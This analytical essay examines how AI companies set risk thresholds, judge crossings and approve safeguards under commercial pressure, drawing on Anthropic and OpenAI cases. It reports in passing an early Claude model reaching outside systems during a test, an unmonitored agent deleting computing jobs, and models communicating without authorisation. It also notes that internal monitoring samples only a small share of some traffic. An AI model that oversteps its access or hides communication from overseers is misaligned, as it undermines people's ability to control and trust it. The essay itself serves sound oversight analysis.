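In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A figure that large is consistent with overall progress only doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, estimated that researchers would have to be about ten times as fast to double overall progress. Software is only one source of progress, so it would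 have to improve roughly two to three times as fast. Labour is only one input to software, and if it matters about as much as compute, it would have to grow by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra adds a bit more because new ideas get harder to find.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold. This is reasonable if current progress is compared with Anthropic's earlier pace. But the July policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be today without AI, and METR's estimates may be below that.

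Suppose Anthropic used to improve by 10 points a year and now improves by 20, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. Other factors explain the remaining 2 points, so without AI it would improve by 12. Its actual pace is only 1.67 times that, and it would need 24 to meet the threshold. But if progress without AI would have slowed below 10, Anthropic would meet it. So people who agree on the current pace can still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold if they assume different paces without AI, and no test of a model can settle which assumption is right.

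### The declaration in the share prospectus

Anthropic changed its answer in the prospectus for its share sale, five days after METR's reports came out. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant passage. On 26 October, the company wrote that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, basing this on its expectations and overall pace "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

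The April rewording made this declaration possible by letting expected progress count. The February definition required a particular model to cross the threshold, and Anthropic had just decided that its newest model had not. The rewording counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that changed its definition only to avoid strict findings would probably not have included expected progress.

Counting expectations is also sensible, because benchmark scores reflect how good a company's research was some months ago, when it was building the models it is now testing. If Anthropic waited for the scores to confirm a doubling, it might be well past the threshold before it acted.

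But outsiders can't check Anthropic's expectation about future models as they could check a score, because the company didn't name the models, give a date or say how much acceleration it expected. METR says the redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so the public learned of one of the company's most important findings from an amended paragraph in a document for investors.

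### Commercial bias, honest doubt or secrecy

Some of this record suggests commercial bias, but it is not strong evidence. Three of Anthropic's choices favoured the lenient answer: it counted a missing answer as a reassuring one, made its threshold harder to cross shortly before a close decision, and chose public wording that was more comforting than its private estimate. But if each choice had been equally likely to go either way, all three would have favoured leniency one time in eight. Reviewers are also more likely to complain about errors that make a company look safer.

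Anthropic's limited stake in the outcome also counts against this explanation. After the February rewrite, crossing the threshold no longer committed the company to a general pause. It instead planned ambitious security research, complete logs of its important AI development work, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. These measures require money and staff time, but they are far less expensive than stopping development. Crossing the threshold could also trigger some of Anthropic's promises to delay, but only in particular competitive situations. The case is therefore a poor guide to how Anthropic would judge a threshold if crossing it meant giving up a major product.

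By November, the commercial incentive may even have favoured declaring a crossing. If the business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, as Mowshowitz thinks, investors might welcome evidence that this is working. A week after the declaration, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which covers the sale of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. A company selling shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks, since investors may sue over important omissions. The timing is about equally consistent with salesmanship, legal caution and a sincere change of mind.

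Honest uncertainty explains the August finding better than bias does. The central estimate was just under a factor of two, the plausible range extended well to either side, and METR's researchers, who took no payment from Anthropic for the work, leaned the same way as Anthropic's own. Uncertainty is a weaker explanation for the public wording. Anthropic told readers that its confidence had fallen but left out the most useful fact, that its own staff thought it plausible they had already passed a factor of two.

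Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied to METR's assessment on X. According to Brinsa, who cites the Associated Press, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up.

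This is a reasonable argument for withholding a training method or a breakdown of what caused the acceleration. Anyone worried about a race between AI companies should want some of that information kept private. It is a much weaker argument for writing "less than 2" instead of "about 2", because rivals would have learned very little from "about 2". Secrecy also serves two interests, since a detail that would help a competitor build dangerous AI sooner would also help it take Anthropic's customers. Readers of the published version can't tell which interest was behind a particular redaction.

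METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get any assessment, but thinks Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full version.

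## How does a company decide that its safeguards are enough?

A company judging its safeguards has no single number to aim for, unlike the argument over automated research, which centered on a factor of two. The company must decide whether several imperfect protections together leave a risk it can accept, and must keep reassessing this for as long as the model is in use.

### What the company has to judge

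Filters, monitoring, access checks and security against theft do different jobs, so staff have to judge each of them as well as the whole.

A misuse filter, typically another AI model, has to be fast and inexpensive to run, so it can't examine each exchange closely. Monitoring software can take longer and use a more powerful model, but by the time it finds something, the user may already have the answer. Account checks matter because some customers, such as vaccine researchers, may need answers that the filter would block. A thief who copies the model's weights can run it without any of these protections.

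A safeguard can work well and still cover too little. Anthropic monitors its internal use of its models for signs that they are misbehaving. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company checks all of one kind of traffic but only 0.2 percent of another, and the cybersecurity incidents that led it to raise a risk rating all happened in the second kind. If a model misbehaved in 500 exchanges of the second kind, the monitor would have only about a 63 percent chance of checking at least one of them.

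Outsiders often can't tell how good a protection is. The same post counts ten controls against theft of the weights, such as requiring two people to approve access. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them and didn't say which six.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers in dangerous industries such as nuclear power have long written safety cases. A good safety case states its assumptions so that critics can look for a false one that would undermine the conclusion.

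Suppose the company selling Heron, the imaginary biology model, expects 20 groups a year to seek its help with an attack. The filter stops 90 percent of them, and monitoring catches half of the rest in time, which leaves one group a year. Heron's help raises that group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and a successful attack would kill a million people. The residual risk is an average of 900 extra deaths a year, compared with 18,000 if Heron had no safeguards.

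Layered safeguards are much less reassuring if they can all fail for the same reason. The calculation above assumes that the monitoring still catches half of the groups that get past the filter. If whatever defeats the filter also defeats the monitoring, two groups get through each year and the residual risk doubles.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) comes close to a full safety case but does not estimate deaths, because the company thought it could not make confident quantitative statements about catastrophic risk. It wrote the report when it introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Anthropic assumed that people without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon, so they would need a method that reliably got most of their questions past the filters. It argued that such methods were hard to find,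 and that it would usually learn of a public one quickly and could often fix the problem within ten days. It then considered other routes, such as buying a secret method, abusing a trusted customer's account or stealing the model's weights, and judged each unlikely.

Anthropic expected a highly effective public method to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker who needed 30 days of help would take 150 to 300 days to get it, giving Anthropic many chances to notice. But an attacker who needed only one day of help would wait about a week on average. Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't confident about how likely this case was, and that its safeguards gave less assurance against it.

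The evidence from testing was fairly strong but came from a different filter. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version once, but only four did so on all eight test questions. Anthropic warned that the filters it put into production might be easier to defeat because they were smaller and were meant to block fewer harmless requests. In automated tests, the new version stopped 98.3 percent of a set of attacks from earlier testing, compared with 93.1 percent for an older version. This result is less reassuring about new attacks than about known ones.

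### How much is enough?

The companies' standards for safeguards leave most of the decision to whoever applies them.

| Standard | When safeguards are enough | What remains to be judged |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on misuse, May 2025 | They are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the ability | How much persistence they must withstand |
| Anthropic on theft, May 2025 | The weights are "highly protected" against most attackers | Which attackers count, and how much protection is high |
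| OpenAI, April 2025 | They sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | How small a risk is sufficiently small |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | The company finds the remaining risk acceptable | What is acceptable |

Heron's safeguards cut the expected harm by 95 percent. One executive could call that sufficient, while another could reply that no company should accept 900 expected deaths a year. Both would be using "sufficiently" in its ordinary sense, and neither would be breaking OpenAI's rule.

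Anthropic addressed this problem openly in its 2025 report, interpreting "robust" as requiring it to identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. It acknowledged that others might read the standard as covering every route or requiring protections that never failed. It rejected those readings partly because its policy also required rapid repairs, which would make little sense if the defences had to be perfect. It also thought extreme measures would cost far more than they were worth.

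That is a good argument against demanding perfection, but many standards lie between perfection and "significant obstacles". The same policy also required Anthropic to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to consistently obtain seriously dangerous help. That sounds stricter, since an obstacle can be significant and still fail fairly often. Anthropic chose its interpretation in the same document where it concluded that it had met the standard.

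Anthropic's current policy sets its ideal standard only as a recommendation to the industry. As Mowshowitz summarises it, no developer's models should significantly increase any user's ability to cause a catastrophe, and neither should theft of a model, even if malicious insiders have a lot of access. For its own models, Anthropic relies on its risk reports. A company can't fail a test that consists only of describing its risks, so more depends on whether anyone objects to what it describes.

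### Wrongly blocked requests and exemptions

A company has to keep reviewing a filter after approving it, because attackers adapt and customers complain. Suppose Heron receives a million biology requests a day, ten of them from attackers, and its filter wrongly blocks one percent of the harmless ones. It will block about 10,000 harmless requests a day and at most ten dangerous ones. Almost everyone it blocks will be an innocent customer, who then has a reason to try a competitor's model.

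Staff can sometimes make a filter more accurate, but often they can reduce one kind of mistake only by increasing another. In one experiment, Anthropic retrained a filter on variations of known attacks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11 percent to 0.53 percent, but wrongful blocks on one set of advanced science questions rose from 17.9 percent to 21.5 percent. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce wrongful blocks by training on more examples of harmless biology. Until it did, someone had to decide whether the added protection justified blocking more harmless questions.

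Anthropic's procedures made the effect on legitimate users one factor in choosing how to respond to a newly discovered weakness. If several temporary safeguards were safe enough, the company promised to choose the one that changed customers' experience least. This is sensible if staff settle the safety question first. But "safe enough" is vague, and someone who already knows which option customers would prefer may find it easier to believe that this option is safe enough.

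Exemptions raise the same problem in decisions about individual customers. Anthropic lets some organisations use its models without the blocking filters if they have a legitimate need. It checks who they are, whether they follow its rules and how well they protect their accounts. Each exemption may be reasonable, but it adds another organisation whose employees could misuse the model or lose control of an account. If the company refuses, it may lose a specific customer, while the added risk from granting an exemption is small, uncertain and shared with everyone else.

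Anthropic wants to store data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can look for patterns across requests, because dangerous projects may involve many requests that each look harmless. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company has already caught attacks on its customers this way. But the post suggests that companies in heavily regulated industries might leave over this storage.

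Karnofsky, who worked on the 2025 safeguards report, found that having to write everything down helped staff resist this pressure. When they later discussed granting an exemption or changing a filter, someone often pointed out that they would "have to explain why" in the next update. He thought this discouraged changes that increased risk, though it didn't rule out every exception. Writing the report had also shown staff where their protections were weakest.

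This is believable, and it is an easy way to impose discipline, though staff can explain only the changes they know about. It works best if the explanation reaches someone who might object, but Anthropic kept parts of the report internal, including the details of its threat models. Its newer risk reports may help, since Anthropic expected to publish one every three to six months, whereas the old policy required it to re-approve its safeguards only once a year.

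### Which insiders count?

Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved. Anthropic defined sophisticated insiders as people who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

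Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that theft contributed little to the risk of amateurs making weapons, and that the risks from a model able to do a junior researcher's job didn't depend on theft. It also promised to keep strong controls against other insiders and to improve its protections over time.

The argument about amateurs is reasonable. A small terrorist group is unlikely to recruit an Anthropic engineer, and would find it easier to misuse the product. The argument about automated research is weaker, because a rival developer or a government could gain a lot from stealing a model that does research. Excluding insiders may also weaken protection against outsiders, since hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, which gives them that employee's access to the weights.

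Karnofsky's account suggests that the old standard was unclear. Some people at Anthropic believed it required them to stop even technically skilled employees who were authorised to use the weights, while others thought the goal was lower. Karnofsky considered the higher goal unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic resolved the ambiguity in favour of the lower one, which he thought it probably met even without one of its main new controls, a limit on how quickly data could leave its systems.

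The new wording created another ambiguity. Anthropic runs its models partly in other companies' data centres, and it had promised in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that a model's weights can be no more secure than the companies that host them, and that Anthropic was therefore probably breaking its promise. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied the same protections in cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He later indicated that the May amendment dealt with the concern.

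That reply makes sense if "insiders" includes some people at the hosting companies, which many readers would not expect. In the discussion that followed, estimates of how many people the exclusion covered ranged from about 50 to 3,000. Karnofsky defended the broader reading of "insider", but he had taken "sophisticated" insiders to mean people authorised to use the weights themselves. He said he had asked around and still didn't know why the policy referred to access to systems instead.

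Commercial pressure probably explains the timing of the amendment better than ambiguity does. Under the old wording, Anthropic might have had to delay Opus 4 or adopt expensive temporary measures, and its stated reasons for the change did not include any new evidence about insiders. A more innocent possibility is that staff noticed the problem only when they first had to apply the standard to a real model. Outsiders can't tell whether the company met the old standard the day before the amendment.

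Anthropic didn't restore the old requirement after the launch. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, read the February 2026 rewrite as requiring protection against insider threats. But Anthropic's protections still didn't cover sophisticated insiders, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic said no leading developer could yet stop such attackers.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

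In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its most advanced coding model at the time and the first it had classed as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had chosen the stricter classification, so the dispute was only about what that classification required it to do.

Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's framework, the High rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. Unlike misuse filters, which guard against users, these guard against the model itself acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI wrote at the beginning of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but much later acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

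OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way of measuring. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that can find security flaws but needs constant supervision has fewer opportunities to cause trouble on its own. But if OpenAI couldn't measure the model's independence, it couldn't show that the model lacked it. OpenAI applied the stricter safeguards when it was unsure whether ChatGPT agent had crossed its biology threshold, whereas its uncertainty about GPT-5.3-Codex's independence led to the more lenient result.

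Ambiguity alone is therefore a weak explanation. If OpenAI had always intended the narrower rule, it could have corrected the text before it had a model ready to launch. Publishing an earlier internal document that used the narrow reading would help show that the company was sincere. Commercial pressure would explain why it chose the reading that let it launch without further work, but there is no public estimate of what the disputed safeguards would have cost. OpenAI may also have made a drafting mistake and then been reluctant to let it delay a product. As Gallagher points out, no independent body could settle the question before the model went on sale.

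### Eleven months without a filter

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The gap began in May 2025, when the company first released models with those filters, and lasted until April 2026. The roughly 50,000 people with access had around 133 million exchanges with the models.

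A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filter's blocking and the record of what it would have flagged, so nothing reached reviewers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had left outside vendors to vet these contractors, and many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even fairly basic threats. Anthropic thought someone planning an attack could probably have been hired, for example to test the models' defences.

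The gap opened in the same month as the 2025 safety case and contradicted several parts of it. Anthropic had written that it vetted exempt users itself, and that it expected few periods when the filters were down and harmful requests got through. It had also promised to keep an inventory of where its models were running and whether the safeguards still worked there.

Anthropic later had one of its models search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate tests of the defences. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen conversations from those tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

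That conclusion is probably right, but the review was weakest on the test conversations, where an attacker would most likely have been hiding. Anthropic thought an attacker could have been hired as a tester, and a tester's dangerous questions would have looked like part of the job. If 5 percent of the 378 test conversations had been genuine attempts to get help, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in five.

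Anthropic also corrected its February risk report, which had overlooked the contractor platforms. It now rates the risk at that time from known kinds of biological and chemical weapons as low instead of very low. It wrote that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. A second incident supports that worry. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could reach the powerful Mythos Preview without its biology filters. Anthropic closed that route the day it found out.

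Error explains the eleven-month gap much better than commercial motives or an ambiguous rule. The rule wasn't vague, and Anthropic gained little from leaving the filters off for its contractors. It also published the mistake when it could probably have kept it quiet. The Next Web notes that no rival has disclosed a comparable failure in its own safeguards, though rivals may have had them.

Mowshowitz was troubled less by the mistake than by how long it lasted and how many people it affected. If someone claimed to have got around Anthropic's filters, he would now think there was a good chance they had found a route with no filter. The UK government's AI Security Institute has found more weaknesses in the filters than Anthropic's other testers, but even excellent tests of a filter won't reveal places where nobody has switched it on.

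Mistakes like this also last longer than mistakes in the other direction. If the setting had wrongly blocked 50,000 contractors from working, they would have complained within hours, but nobody had a reason to complain when it wrongly let everything through. So even when engineers make honest mistakes equally often in both directions, the lenient ones will tend to remain uncorrected unless the company looks for them. Anthropic was already testing in 2025 whether its safeguards worked consistently across its products, but it hadn't considered that the risk could arise on its contractors' platforms.

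## Which of the three decisions is most exposed to commercial bias?

A company's judgement of its own safeguards is probably the decision most exposed to commercial bias at present. Its judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold is nearly as exposed, and would be more so at any company where a crossing alone kept a product off the market. Setting the threshold is less exposed because anyone can read the result, although a badly set threshold can do damage for years.

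The table rates each decision on the five criteria drawn from research on conflicts of interest. A high rating means more exposure.

| | Line placement | Crossing determination | Safeguard adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Medium: affects many models, but often none that is about to launch | Varies: high if a crossing stops a launch, otherwise low | High: determines who can buy the model, and adds running costs |
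| Discretion | High: the company writes the rule | High for models near the threshold, low for the rest | High: nobody has agreed what "sufficient" means |
| Hidden from outsiders | Low: the wording is public | High: most of the evidence is private | High: the details are secret and change often |
| Closeness to launch | Usually low | High | High, and the decisions continue after launch |
| Difficulty of correction | Medium: a company can reverse a change, but it applies to every model until then | High: a mistake may come to light only after misuse | Medium: filters are quick to fix, but nobody can take back stolen weights |

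Adding up the ratings would be misleading, because secret evidence and vague rules leave room for honest mistakes but don't give anyone a commercial reason to make them unless the company has a stake in the decision. Crossing determinations and safeguard decisions also differ mainly in that stake. Since Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it has usually had little to lose by declaring a crossing, but OpenAI still has a lot to lose by declaring one at its Critical level.

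### The case for each decision

If a company words a threshold leniently, its staff can test every later model carefully, report the results honestly, and still let a dangerous one through. Leaving out a danger has a similar effect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* points out that cyberattack has no separate chapter or risk rating in the company's report, although cyber incidents prompted more of the report's changes than anything else. Outsiders also have little influence over the scenarios that thresholds are based on. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 25 percent for outside validation of its risk models, because only the company's own advisory group approves them.

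But changes to a threshold are easy to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report, including two rewritten thresholds, and critics can compare the old and new wording.

They can't do that with a crossing determination, which staff make by weighing mostly private evidence while a product waits to be released. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. As tests become less informative, the answer depends more on the judgement of people who work for the company.

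Anthropic has given up a little of this discretion. It tests whether models can diagnose research problems that its staff have already solved, and thinks a score of 85 percent would indicate a model that could replace its research staff. Mowshowitz reports that its strongest internal model scored 62.8 percent. Outsiders can now hold the company to the 85 percent figure, though they can't run the test themselves because the problems are internal. The figure also applies only to replacing researchers, while the close decision in August was about how much AI speeds them up. Anthropic has no comparable test for that.

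A company keeps making decisions about its safeguards after launch, and most are too small to publish. The overall judgement of how much risk remains is a bigger decision, but it is very imprecise. Anthropic estimated the chances that somebody would attempt to make a novel biological weapon, succeed and then use it. Mowshowitz reports that the combined estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. Two executives could accept every number in the analysis and still disagree about whether the safeguards were good enough.

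Mistakes in safeguards can also go unnoticed for a long time. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into other organisations' systems during a cybersecurity test because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search that found this incident and three similar ones. In another case, an unmonitored AI agent deleted many computing jobs, and staff learned of the agent only because the jobs were gone. Neither mistake had an obvious commercial motive, but a commercially convenient choice could stay hidden just as easily.

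### Equal distortions with unequal consequences

An example with invented numbers shows how much a small distortion can matter. Suppose a company measures dangerous biological ability on a scale where the threshold is 70. Heron, the imaginary biology model, has a true score of 72, so it should get the stronger safeguards. The company's test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, so about two thirds of results fall within 5 points of the true score.

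| What the company does | Chance that Heron counts as below the threshold |
|---|---|
| Runs one honest test | 34% |
| Runs three honest tests and averages them | 24% |
| Raises the threshold to 74 | 66% |
| Draws out 4 points too little of Heron's ability | 66% |
| Runs three honest tests and keeps the lowest score | 72% |

Raising the threshold by 4 points has the same effect on Heron as a test that understates its score by 4 points. Outsiders could discover the higher threshold by comparing two public documents, but to discover the weak test they would need access to the model and the skill to get a higher score from it. Keeping only the lowest of three scores distorts the result most, even though staff ran every test properly. Outsiders could catch this only if they knew about the other two tests. The person who chose the lowest score might sincerely believe that the other two tests had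 gone wrong.

A raised threshold also does damage for longer than a single weak test, because it makes a mistake more likely for every model. Suppose the company releases three more models after Heron, with true abilities of 74, 76 and 78. With one honest test each and the threshold at 70, it would wrongly clear an average of 0.7 of the four models. A single weak test of Heron increases that average to 1.0, while moving the threshold to 74 increases it to 1.7. If weak testing becomes a habit, it does as much damage as the higher threshold and is much harder to notice.

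Now suppose the company has correctly found that Heron is above the threshold and has built a filter that blocks 93 percent of attacks on average. The company requires the filter to block at least 95 percent of 200 test attacks. The filter has about a 17 percent chance of passing by luck. If the company lowers the requirement to 92 percent, that chance rises to about 76 percent.

The company could also get a passing result without changing the requirement. If engineers make a small fix after each failure and test again with 200 new attacks, the filter has about an even chance of passing at least once in four tries, even if the fixes don't improve it. Retesting after a repair is normal engineering, so the people involved could do this without feeling that they were bending a rule.

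This mistake does less harm than wrongly clearing Heron. A filter that blocks 93 percent of attacks lets through 7 in 100, while one that just meets the requirement lets through 5. A wrongly cleared Heron has no special filter. So the decision most exposed to bias isn't necessarily the one where bias does the most damage.

### Does the pressure move?

If one decision becomes harder to bias, the company may have more reason to bias another. Heron can go on sale in the spring if it counts as below the threshold or if its filter passes. Karnofsky felt pressure on both judgements at Anthropic.

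With one honest test of Heron and the 95 percent requirement for the filter, the company has about a 45 percent chance of launching on time. Lowering the requirement to 92 percent raises that to 84 percent, a gain of 39 points. If an outside tester proves that Heron is above the threshold, the launch depends entirely on the filter, and the same change raises the chance from 17 to 76 percent, a gain of 59 points. The company then gains about half as much again from a lenient decision about the filter, even though everyone there is as honest as before.

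Several real cases look like this. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter treatment just after narrowing the security standard that treatment required. OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High and then read the safeguard rules narrowly. OpenAI also found that Astra might be Critical before deciding which safeguards that level required.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. A company usually has to defend its safeguards only after a strict judgment that its model has crossed the threshold, so disputes about safeguards would follow strict judgments even if commercial pressure had not shifted to the safeguard decision. When a company too readily concludes that its model is below the threshold, there is no safeguard decision to dispute.

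Accounting offers a better test. Managers who want to report higher profits can choose favourable bookkeeping estimates or change how they run the business, for example by cutting research spending. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002 after accounting scandals, made the first method riskier. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that firms that only just reached important profit targets after the law relied less on bookkeeping and more on changes to the business than similar firms had before it.

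Later researchers disagree about how well this holds up. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* supports many of the original conclusions but suggests that they need adjusting. *Earnings management in the short and long term post regulation periods* contradicts the main one, finding that firms made fewer business changes of this kind after the law, in both the short and the long term, while bookkeeping manipulation fell at first and then returned to its old level. If that is right, firms didn't switch to another method, and the original problem came back once the law's effect wore off.

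Commercial pressure could plausibly move from one decision to another, but it won't necessarily. That probably depends on whether the next decision is also easy to bias without anyone noticing, as safeguard decisions usually are.

Fixing one decision can still help even if all the commercial pressure moves to the other decisions, because launching Heron with a slightly weak filter is less dangerous than launching it with no filter.

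### Decisions against a company's interest

Companies sometimes make strict decisions that cost them money, and the best example is a safeguard decision. When Anthropic's tests showed that Mythos was much better at cyberattack than earlier models, the company kept it from general release until the safeguards for Fable, the public version, were ready. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so its own rules didn't require it to give up those sales. This counts against ranking safeguard decisions as the most exposed. But the ranking reflects how much pressure and opportunity a company has, and a company can resist strong pressure in one case and still give in more often than it would under weaker pressure.

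In August 2026, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. According to The Next Web, the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. That detail comes from a review of the report, which Anthropic had its own model write and then published. The higher rating was embarrassing but didn't delay a product, so it is weak evidence of what the company would do if a launch depended on the rating.

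Another objection is that companies have strong selfish reasons to be careful. If somebody used Heron in an attack, its maker could lose customers and face lawsuits and much stricter regulation. Suppose a delay would cost the company $100 million and a disaster $20 billion. If releasing early has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the disaster, the expected loss is only $20 million and the delay looks too expensive. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $200 million and the delay is worth it even for a company that cares only about money.

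Fear of disaster therefore makes companies more careful when their executives believe disaster is fairly likely. But executives base that belief on the same risk assessments that commercial pressure may have biased. The fear also does more to deter mistakes that the public would trace back to the company. If a user publishes a way past Heron's filter, the public can tell which company's filter failed, but few people would learn that staff had run the biology trial a little too weakly two years earlier.

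Being open about mistakes can also put a company at a disadvantage. Anthropic disclosed three of its four internet incidents on 30 July 2026, and by 10 August it had received a letter about them from Greg Casar, a US congressman. In a follow-up letter, Casar's office complained that the company still hadn't said whether it would commit to guardrails that would guarantee the incidents wouldn't happen again. These are fair questions for a legislator to ask, but a company that had kept quiet about similar incidents wouldn't have had to answer them.

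### Whose mistakes become public

Anthropic's openness also skews the evidence. Suppose two companies each make ten equally serious mistakes, and one publishes eight of them while the other publishes one. Counting published cases would make the more open company look eight times worse.

Mowshowitz tried to allow for this when he read the August risk report. He would have expected Anthropic to have made mistakes at least as bad as those it described, but hadn't expected it to reveal them all, so the report slightly improved his opinion of the company. His conclusion assumes that Anthropic didn't leave out the worst mistakes, and even Anthropic's record is selective. The model that reviewed the report noted that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about its models' alignment, and thought the company could have published a less specific account.

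In its report on its models' unauthorised communication with one another, quoted by Casar's office, OpenAI admits that one of its teams had seen this communication as early as late May, but that nobody escalated it as a serious problem. This resembles Anthropic's slow discovery of its own failures, and suggests that the weakness isn't limited to one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, which makes it less dependent on what each company chooses to publish. But it assesses the risk of AI agents going rogue inside those companies, so it is little help in comparing how they set thresholds or approve launches.

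Uneven disclosure also distorts comparisons between the three decisions. When a company rewords a threshold, outsiders can usually read both the old and new texts, so they know about most changes. A safeguard failure becomes public if the company admits it or an outsider notices the damage. A test that staff ran too weakly may leave no public trace, and the most thorough outside review of a crossing determination covered only one company and one danger. A count of known cases would therefore probably make threshold setting look the most biased and crossing determinations the least, even if bias were equally common in all three.

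## Which outside check fits which decision, and does the law supply it?

Each of the three decisions needs a different outside check. People outside the company should have a say in setting thresholds, retest models that come close to them, and test and inspect safeguards for as long as a model is in use. New laws in California, New York and Illinois supply part of the check on safeguards and a little of the check on whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they let each company write its own thresholds. The European Union's rules go further on all three decisions, though companies there still mostly decide how much risk is acceptable.

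### Thresholds need another author

An outside check on a threshold has to give someone outside the company authority over its wording. Without that authority, outsiders who spot a lenient threshold can only complain. More testing wouldn't help, because staff would compare the results with the same lenient wording.

In the United States, a private body called the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules that listed companies must use to measure profit, and the securities regulator enforces them. Companies apply the rules to their own books, and auditors check the result. A similar body for AI could decide how much help to a novice counts as significant, and which year's tools to use as the baseline. Anthropic and OpenAI would then judge their models against the same definition, and neither could change it in the week of a launch.

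Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one and follow its rules. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition would lead the regulators to invent better methods than a government agency would. But AI companies would also have a reason to hire the most lenient regulator, so the government would have to measure outcomes and take licences away from regulators that fell short. That is hard when the outcome is a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. If a single body set the standard, companies couldn't choose a more lenient one, but any mistake it made would affect them all.

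Two smaller measures don't need a new institution. A company could publish its reasons for a change before it takes effect, and a loosened rule could apply only after a waiting period, so that it can't help a model about to launch.

A 90-day wait would have delayed Anthropic's May 2026 rewording of its novel-weapons threshold until 24 August. The old wording, based on significant help, would then still have applied to Claude Mythos 5, released in June. Anthropic thought that, without safeguards, the model could give such help, so the company would probably have had to argue that the resulting weapons fell short of the old wording's higher level of harm.

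People could argue about whether a mixed revision like that one loosens the threshold. The simplest solution is to apply both wordings during the wait and treat a model as having crossed if it meets either. A company might occasionally need an exception, for example if a badly worded threshold applied to every harmless model, but someone else should grant it.

### Crossing determinations need a second test

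Outsiders can't tell from a system card how hard the staff tried to draw out a model's abilities. They have to test the model themselves, using a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and about as much time and computing power as a serious attacker would have.

In the earlier example, an honest test had a 34 percent chance of wrongly clearing Heron, the imaginary biology model, and a weak test had a 66 percent chance. If the company's test is weak but an outside team runs an honest one, and Heron is cleared only when both tests put it below the threshold, the chance of wrongly clearing it falls to 23 percent, assuming the tests' errors are independent. Requiring both tests also wrongly flags more harmless models. A model whose true score is 4 points below the threshold would wrongly count as dangerous 21 percent of the time with one honest test and 38 percent with two.

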